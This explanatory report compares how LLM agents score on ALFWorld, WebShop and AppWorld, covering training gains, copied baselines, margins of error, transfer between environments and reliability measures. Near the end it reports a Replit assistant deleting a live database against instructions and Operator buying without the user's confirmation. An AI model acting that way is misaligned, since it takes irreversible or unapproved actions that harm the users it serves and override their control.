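| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 7.8% | 19.5% | 78.3% |
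| Qwen2.5-14B | AppWorld | 0.0% | 10.5% | 27.6% |

AppWorld was already the hardest environment for these models before training, even with twice as many parameters, and training widened the gap. The October 2026 results therefore differ largely because Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.4-mini can already program well enough for AppWorld, while the older, smaller Qwen2.5 models often can't.

Reinforcement learning needs some successful runs to learn from, and a small model may have too few in AppWorld. For this reason, *Regularized Score Centering* first trains its 4-billion-parameter model to imitate 539 actions from AppWorld's official solutions. In WebShop, the same base model starts reinforcement learning without this step. AppWorld also has far fewer training tasks than ALFWorld or WebShop.

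Another reason training works well on WebShop is that much of the difficulty for an untrained model comes from not knowing its rules, such as how the program matches attributes and how soon to stop comparing products. These rules are the same in every run, so an agent can learn them from the reward. People and models that shop without feedback can't learn them this way.

Training can make one environment easier for an agent and another harder. Liu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model already trained briefly in WebShop. Further training in ALFWorld raised its success rate there from 25.8% to 73.0% but lowered its WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%. Further training in WebShop instead raised its success rate there from 34.4% to 58.0% but lowered its ALFWorld success rate from 25.8% to 10.8%.

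### Trained agents in AppWorld: from 28% to 87%

Small trained models don't always do badly in AppWorld. The table compares three training set-ups with very different results. For *Explore More, Drift Less*, it gives the limits from the larger test budget.

| | Wang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Explore More, Drift Less* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
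| Training steps | 50 | 100 | 90 |
| Turns per run | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Text limit in tokens | 13,000 for the prompt | 28,048 for the prompt | About 61,000 in total |
| Success rate | 27.6% | 66.2% on test-normal, 36.8% on test-challenge | 86.9% on test-normal, 67.6% on test-challenge |

Li and colleagues started with a much stronger agent. With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-32B completed 39.2% of test-normal tasks, more than the 14-billion-parameter model in the first column completed after training. They also gave it more turns, more than twice as much text and twice as many training steps. With so many differences, we can't tell from the gap between 27.6% and 66.2% which of the two graph methods is better.

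Model size alone doesn't explain the results either, because the best agent has 14 billion parameters. It uses a newer base model, and *Explore More, Drift Less* lists other results that suggest how much this matters. AgentEvolver, another trained agent, completed 48.7% of test-normal with Qwen2.5-14B, while ESAT completed 75.2% with Qwen3-14B. SGCD, based on the still newer Qwen3.5 with only 4 billion parameters, reached 45.6% on test-normal and 27.0% on test-challenge. The agent from *ProST*, built on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, scored about the same on test-normal (46.4%) but only 17.8% on test-challenge.

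These agents differ in training method as well as base model, so the figures don't precisely measure the effect of the base model. They do show that small models can complete AppWorld tasks. A 14-billion-parameter agent with a recent base model, suitable training and a long enough context completed a larger share of AppWorld's test-normal tasks than the trained 7-billion-parameter agent above completed in WebShop.

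The larger budget accounts for only part of this success. It raised the agent's average by less than 4 points on test-normal, but by more than 11 on test-challenge. Much of the difficulty of the longest AppWorld tasks therefore comes from the space they take up.

### Trained WebShop agents and the human score

The success rates of trained agents in WebShop, such as the 78.3% above, are higher than the human experts' 59.6% in 2022, but the comparison is fair only if the agents and the people searched the same catalogue. The experts searched the full catalogue of about 1.18 million products, but the public code loads only 1,000 by default. Li and colleagues don't report the size of their catalogue, and Wang and colleagues don't include it in their list of WebShop settings.

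The size of the catalogue could matter a great deal. A search returns 50 products, which is 5% of a catalogue of 1,000, so even a clumsy query will probably find the right one. In the full shop, 50 products are about 0.004% of the catalogue. A smaller shop also contains fewer substitutes that meet every requirement, which makes the task harder, but the easier search probably matters more.

Ma and colleagues also don't state which catalogue they used to test the untrained models, so those models' results of 40% to 44% don't show that people are still ahead. The trained agents had the further advantage of having practised with the scoring program. Their results are good evidence that reinforcement learning works in WebShop, but showing that they shop better than people would require a test with the same catalogue and requests, and with people who had also had time to learn the scoring.

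### Which benchmarks still separate strong agents

ALFWorld no longer separates the best trained agents. Two agents described earlier, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, each completed all but three of the 134 tasks in unseen rooms (97.8%). A better agent could gain at most 2.2 percentage points, less than the usual variation between training runs. ALFWorld can still separate untrained models, whose scores spanned 27 points in the October 2026 comparison. Some of that range may reflect how quickly a model adapts to the game's commands. In the TALES tests of early 2025, which provided no list of valid commands, the best result was ten of twelve tasks (83.3%).

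WebShop scores have less room to improve than the gap to 100% suggests. In the full shop, even the exhaustive program that knew the hidden labels succeeded on only 84% to 88% of requests. If a similar ceiling applies to the shops in recent papers, an agent at 78% is already close to it. Untrained models are much further below it, but the three in the comparison by Ma and colleagues had success rates within 3.5 points of each other. With only 200 requests, a gap of that size could depend on which requests the researchers happened to use.

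AppWorld leaves the most room for improvement, especially on test-challenge. The agent from *Explore More, Drift Less* failed about a third of the tasks there and completed all three variants of a request in only 50.4% of the 139 scenarios. It completed about 38 more tasks than ESAT, but only about four more full scenarios. Its lead came mostly from completing one or two variants of a request rather than all three.

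AppWorld's public leaderboards have little data on the leading models of 2026. *AppWorld Challenge*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, includes no models newer than 2024. Its best agent uses GPT-4o and has a success rate of 30.2%, while three other GPT-4o agents range from 18.0% to 19.7%. A July 2026 copy of AppWorld's own leaderboard data, held at Stanford's AIMS Lab, covers eight models but no leading model released in 2026. Qwen3-14B is first with 73.2%, which matches the combined result on the two test sets for the agent from *Explore More, Drift Less*. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is second with 62.1%.

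A specialised 14-billion-parameter model thus leads the list largely because the strongest general models aren't on it. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model without hidden reasoning, completed 65.3% of test-normal without training, so current leading models would probably do considerably better. They may come close to the maximum score on test-normal. Test-challenge is more likely to show differences between them, but only new results with a common harness and a generous text limit could confirm this.

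## What can these scores show about an agent's ability?

Scores from ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld are most informative for comparing agents run in the same harness. Every attempt at a task can start from the same state, and a program applies the same test of success to every run. If the agents also have the same prompt, step limit and amount of training, a difference between their scores comes from either the methods being compared or chance.

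*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares four methods of training Qwen2.5-1.5B, using new training runs for all four instead of published results. In ALFWorld, GRPO reached 75.8%, GiGPO 85.5%, HGPO (the method of He and colleagues) 87.8%, and ProGPO, the paper's own method, 90.1%. This is reasonable evidence that the three newer methods improve on GRPO in that set-up, but comparing any of these figures with one from another paper is much less safe.

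### The same method in different papers

The papers on graph methods differ widely in their GRPO baselines for Qwen2.5-1.5B in ALFWorld. The table shows how the researchers obtained each one.

| New method in the paper | GRPO success rate | Training steps | Steps allowed per run | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardFlow | 49.5% | 100 | 25 | One trained agent, tested three times |
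| G2PO | 72.8% | 150 | 50 | Three random seeds |
| SALT | 81.8% | 300 | 50 | Three trained agents, with the last five saved versions of each |

The 72.8% first appeared in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, the GiGPO paper, so the table gives that paper's set-up. Feng and colleagues, who developed RewardFlow, also seem to have sampled the model's words less randomly during training, which would give the agent fewer distinct attempts to learn from.

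Feng and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with 150 training steps and 50 steps per run. With the 1.5B model, GiGPO's success rate rose from 50.8% to 74.2%, and RewardFlow's from 62.8% to 76.8%. The extra steps made more difference than the choice of method and cut RewardFlow's lead from 12.0 percentage points to 2.6. In WebShop, where the limit stayed at 15 steps per run, the lead changed little, from 5.7 points to 6.7.

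Longer training doesn't explain every difference in scores. With the 7B model, GRPO reached 77.6% after 150 training steps in the GiGPO paper but only 72.5% after 300 in the experiments of Li and colleagues, who developed SALT. The methods can also rank differently in different experiments. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an older method that trains a second network to estimate future rewards. With the 1.5B model, it reached 54.4% in the GiGPO paper, 18 points below GRPO, but 83.5% in Li and colleagues' experiments, slightly above GRPO.

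Matching the main settings may not be enough to reproduce a result. The GiGPO paper reports that its method scored 86.7% in ALFWorld with the 1.5B model. The ProGPO paper reports 85.5% after retraining the model with GiGPO. Feng et al. used the original training length and step limit but got only 74.2%, a shortfall they note. He et al. trained models with GiGPO and HGPO using two versions of the same training software and reported the results for each version separately.

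### Copied baselines

Li and colleagues report the same ALFWorld results for prompted models as Wang and colleagues, who developed G2PO. For example, both give 4.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B alone and 12.8% with ReAct. These results match those in the GiGPO paper, and Li and colleagues took only their prompting results from it.

The G2PO paper's results for trained baselines also match those in the GiGPO paper. The GRPO results agree to the decimal, including the standard deviation for each type of chore, so they almost certainly come from the same runs. The G2PO paper also lists Gemini-2.5-Pro beside two newer models, but its Gemini result matches the 2025 figure, so the three models may not have been tested together.

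This copying doesn't necessarily favour G2PO. Wang and colleagues trained their own agents for 100 steps, compared with 150 for the GiGPO paper's baselines, so longer training can't explain G2PO's lead of 22 points over GRPO. They also list the better of two GiGPO variants in each environment. Other differences between the two sets of experiments could still have contributed to the lead over GRPO.

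*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* has the opposite imbalance. It trained its own agent for 250 steps of 128 runs each, a total of 32,000 practice runs. It took most of its baseline results from earlier papers, including the GiGPO paper, in which an agent had 19,200 practice runs. Its comparison with GraphGPO is more reliable because it trained both methods with the same settings.

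*Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) also repeats the GiGPO success rates, so one set of experiments from May 2025 supplies baselines for at least four later papers. If GRPO happened to do badly in those experiments, every new method compared with the copied figure will look better than it should.

### How large a difference can be chance

A test set is a sample of the tasks that an agent could face. For a success rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

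margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A success rate of 80% on ALFWorld's 134 tasks in unseen rooms has a 95% margin of error of 6.8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true rate between about 73% and 87%. The margin is 3.8 points for a rate of 75% on WebShop's 500 test requests. For a rate of 65% on AppWorld's 168 test-normal tasks, the standard formula gives 7.2 points, but it assumes that the tasks are independent. AppWorld has three variants of each request, and an agent tends to succeed on all three or fail on all three. If it always did, the set would amount to 56 independent tests and the margin would be 12.5 points, so the real margin is somewhere between 7.2 and 12.5 points.

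The formula works poorly near 100%. For an agent that completes 131 of 134 ALFWorld tasks (97.8%), the Wilson interval, a better method, gives a range from 93.6% to 99.2%. An agent that scores 95% could therefore be just as good.

Many reported gains are smaller than 7 points. SALT raised GRPO's ALFWorld success rate by 3.4 points with the 1.5B model, for example. This doesn't make all such gains meaningless, because agents that attempt the same tasks share much of the luck in how easy those tasks are. The margin for the difference depends on how often one agent succeeds where the other fails. If only the first agent completes b tasks and only the second completes c, the difference and its approximate margin are:

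(b − c) / n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose agent A completes 115 of the 134 tasks and agent B completes 107, a lead of 6.0 points. If A completed every task that B did and eight more, the margin of error on the lead is 4.0 points, and the lead is probably real. If A alone completed 18 tasks and B alone completed 10, the margin of error is 7.7 points, and the lead could easily be chance. The success rates are the same in both cases, so readers need the results for individual tasks to tell which case applies.

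*HarnessMinusMinus* reports both counts, 603 and 93, for its test of added instructions. Based on these counts, its 24-point gain has a margin of error of about 2 points.

Repeating an experiment with different random seeds shows how much chance affects the score. A language model usually samples its words at random, so the same trained agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time. Feng and colleagues tested one GiGPO agent, trained with RewardFlow's rules for preparing states, three times on the same 128 ALFWorld tasks. It completed 104, 99 and 99 of them. That five-task difference is about as large as RewardFlow's average lead over this agent.

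Averaging several tests reduces this noise but doesn't account for variation between training runs. Based on the spread of Li and colleagues' three training runs, SALT's gain of 3.4 points has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true effect could be zero. By the same calculation, G2PO's gain of 22 points has a margin of about 9 points, so the improvement is clear even though the baseline is copied. Extra seeds don't reduce the uncertainty from the limited choice of tasks, because every repetition uses the same test set.

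Scores also depend on which checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, is tested. Li and colleagues report the average over the last five, while Feng and colleagues test the checkpoint from a fixed step. Reporting the best checkpoint, as Shridhar and colleagues did for BUTLER, tends to inflate the score because the best result is partly luck. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 80% and independent errors on 134 tasks, the best would score about 85% on average. The effect is usually smaller in practice because the checkpoints are all tested on the same tasks.

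Even the order of two methods can change between experiments in the same paper. In the ProGPO paper's main ALFWorld comparison, HGPO scored 2.3 points higher than GiGPO. In its larger-scale runs, GiGPO led HGPO by 93.0% to 89.1% at the last comparable checkpoint. ProGPO scored highest both times, but its 94.5% in the larger runs was only 1.5 points above GiGPO. These percentages are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, in which case the 1.5-point lead would be a difference of two tasks.

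### Does the ability carry over?

New tasks in familiar rooms are the easiest test of whether an agent has learned something general. Unfamiliar rooms are a harder test, and they can change how methods compare. In Feng and colleagues' main experiments, the 1.5B agent trained with GRPO succeeded on 49.5% of tasks in familiar rooms but 34.6% in unfamiliar ones. The RewardFlow agent did about equally well in both, at 62.8% and 66.1%. With the 3B model, RewardFlow's lead over GiGPO shrank from 10.9 points in familiar rooms to 2.6 in unfamiliar ones.

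Agents face a much harder test in an environment they weren't trained in. In a January 2026 study using ALFWorld, WebShop, Sokoban and ScienceWorld, Liu and colleagues trained each agent in a single environment for 150 steps, averaged its last four checkpoints and repeated the experiment with three seeds.

The base model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so a drop in performance there would have been impossible to detect. The researchers therefore first trained it to imitate example runs from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of this starting model and the four agents trained from it.

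| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in the other three. ScienceWorld is the most informative comparison for ALFWorld because its tasks also involve finding and handling objects in rooms. Training in ALFWorld nearly quadrupled the success rate there but cut the ScienceWorld rate from 18.0% to 10.0%, the lowest of any agent. A high ALFWorld score after training is therefore poor evidence of a general ability to carry out physical tasks described in text.

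The table lists the ALFWorld-trained agent's WebShop result as 30.5%, but the figure is uncertain because the paper gives 17.8% elsewhere. Both figures are below the starting model's 38.3%.

Adding irrelevant text to the observations reduced some of these losses. With it, the agent trained in WebShop succeeded on 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 17.0%, which put it above the starting model's score. Its Sokoban and ScienceWorld scores also improved but stayed below the starting model's. Having the agent write out its reasoning during training also helped it keep its abilities in other environments, though this didn't always raise its score in the training environment.

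Agents that imitated examples before training in another environment kept more of their success rate in the environments the examples covered. After training in Sokoban, an agent that had imitated examples lost 11% of its WebShop success rate, compared with 56% for an agent that had not. In Sokoban, which the examples didn't cover, the agents that had imitated examples lost more than those that had not.

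The study covers one fairly small model from 2024 and doesn't include AppWorld. A larger model, or one trained in many environments at once, might keep more of its other abilities.

### Changed interfaces and familiar tasks

An agent can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose testing this by changing the environment's format but not its meaning. They suggest putting data fields in a different order, changing the date format or renaming the inputs of an API. Their measure of robustness is:

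R_env = min(success rate after the change / original success rate, 1)

An ordinary score in each environment covers only one version of the interface. If an AppWorld agent succeeded on 80% of tasks with the original APIs and 60% with renamed inputs, R_env would be 0.75 (60/80). That drop would suggest that the agent had memorised names instead of reading the documentation. For the same test in WebShop, a tester could move the buttons elsewhere on the page. In ALFWorld, the tester could replace "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" with a new command and explain the change in the prompt.

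Rabanser and colleagues measure sensitivity to the wording of requests in the same way, for example by replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan". ALFWorld's standard instructions are a weak test of this sensitivity because they come from a few templates.

A model's training data may also have contained the test tasks or their solutions, which researchers call contamination. These could come from published papers. For example, the appendix to the GiGPO paper, public since May 2025, contains a successful run of the egg-heating task, with the commands and the model's reasoning. A later model could learn from such examples that ALFWorld's "heat" command works while the agent holds the egg. This would raise its score even if it couldn't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

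Contamination is hard to recognise from a score alone. Qwen3.5-397B completed none of the heating tasks in Wang and colleagues' test, which suggests that it hadn't learned this rule, but the result is little evidence about other tasks or models. A more direct test would compare results on the published tasks with results on new ones of the same difficulty. A clear drop on the new tasks would suggest that the model had benefited from seeing the published ones.

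Contamination is harder for readers to recognise than deliberate training in an environment. When researchers train an agent on ALFWorld's training tasks and test it on others, readers know that the agent has practised, but they usually don't know whether a commercial model has.

An audit of a benchmark checks whether it scores results correctly. WebShop's scoring program rejects some purchases that a person would accept. ALFWorld can be too lenient because it checks only the stated goal. In the egg-heating run, the agent earned the full reward even though it left the fridge and the microwave open, and a person who wanted a heated egg would probably not say it had done the chore well.

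### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

An average success rate doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed in 80% of their runs. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while agent B always succeeds on four-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
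| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 99.97% | 80% |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 32.8% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

Researchers often call the second row pass@5 and the third pass^5. Agent A is useful if someone can check each result and try again without consequences. That may be possible for a program that only reads data, but not for one that makes a purchase or a payment. Agent B is more useful for purchases and payments, once its user has learned which tasks it can do.

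The last row is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For T tasks, with p̂_t as the share of successful runs on task t, it is:

C_out = (1/T) Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. An agent that fails every run therefore scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in WebShop, where agents consistently made the wrong purchase on some tasks.

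The consistency score also depends on the number of runs per task. With K runs, its expected value for a task with true success rate p is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K. Agent A would score about 0.42 with ten runs per task and 0.52 with four, although its behaviour is the same. Consistency scores are comparable only if they are based on the same number of runs per task.

An agent can complete a task in one run and fail it in another. For the AppWorld agent from *Explore More, Drift Less*, the share of test-challenge tasks completed at least once in four runs was 16 percentage points higher than the average success rate. The average is the better estimate of how often a user's single attempt would succeed.

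Rabanser and colleagues define twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure how consistent an agent's outcomes, actions, cost and running time are from run to run. An agent can be much more consistent in some of these than in others. On the roommates task, the AppWorld agent of Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had an outcome consistency of 0.92 but rarely made the same sequence of API calls twice. This variation did not harm the result, but it would make the agent's work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistent actions may be less desirable in open-ended work.

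Predictability is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. If it reports 80% confidence, it should succeed about 80% of the time. The usual scores in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld don't measure this. An AppWorld agent can report that it couldn't do a task, but that run counts as a failure, the same as a run in which it paid the wrong person.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, while success rates rose much more. The pattern may differ in ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, but it is a good reason not to treat a higher success rate as proof of greater reliability.

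### Abilities that all three leave out

None of the three standard tests uses a live website or service. WebShop's catalogue is a fixed copy, and AppWorld's apps and users are simulated. Yao and colleagues also ran experiments on the live Amazon and eBay sites, but these were separate from the benchmark and covered only the search for a product. An agent on a live site may encounter a changed page layout, a sold-out product or a service that stops responding. Rabanser and colleagues test the effect of service failures by causing timeouts and faulty replies and measuring how much the success rate falls.

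All three environments give the agent a complete request at the start, and the request doesn't change during the run. The agent can't ask which of two similar jackets the user prefers, and the user never decides halfway through that a payment should go to someone else. A high score therefore shows that the agent can carry out a fixed instruction, but not that it can notice an unclear one or adapt to a new one.

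AppWorld's tests detect some harmful mistakes, such as an extra payment. ALFWorld has no general check for side effects, and WebShop scores only the purchase. But AppWorld doesn't measure how serious a mistake is, so liking one wrong payment and deleting a user's entire mailbox would each count as one failed task.

Rabanser and colleagues measure seriousness separately. They give a violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity, and calculate safety as:

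safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

If an agent broke a rule on 5% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, its safety score would be 0.975. This score looks high, but the 5% could include a disaster. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because good results on other measures could hide such a failure.

They also describe cases in which agents caused harm in ordinary use. An AI assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's web agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. WebShop couldn't detect the second kind of mistake, because every successful run ends with the agent clicking "Buy" without asking for confirmation.
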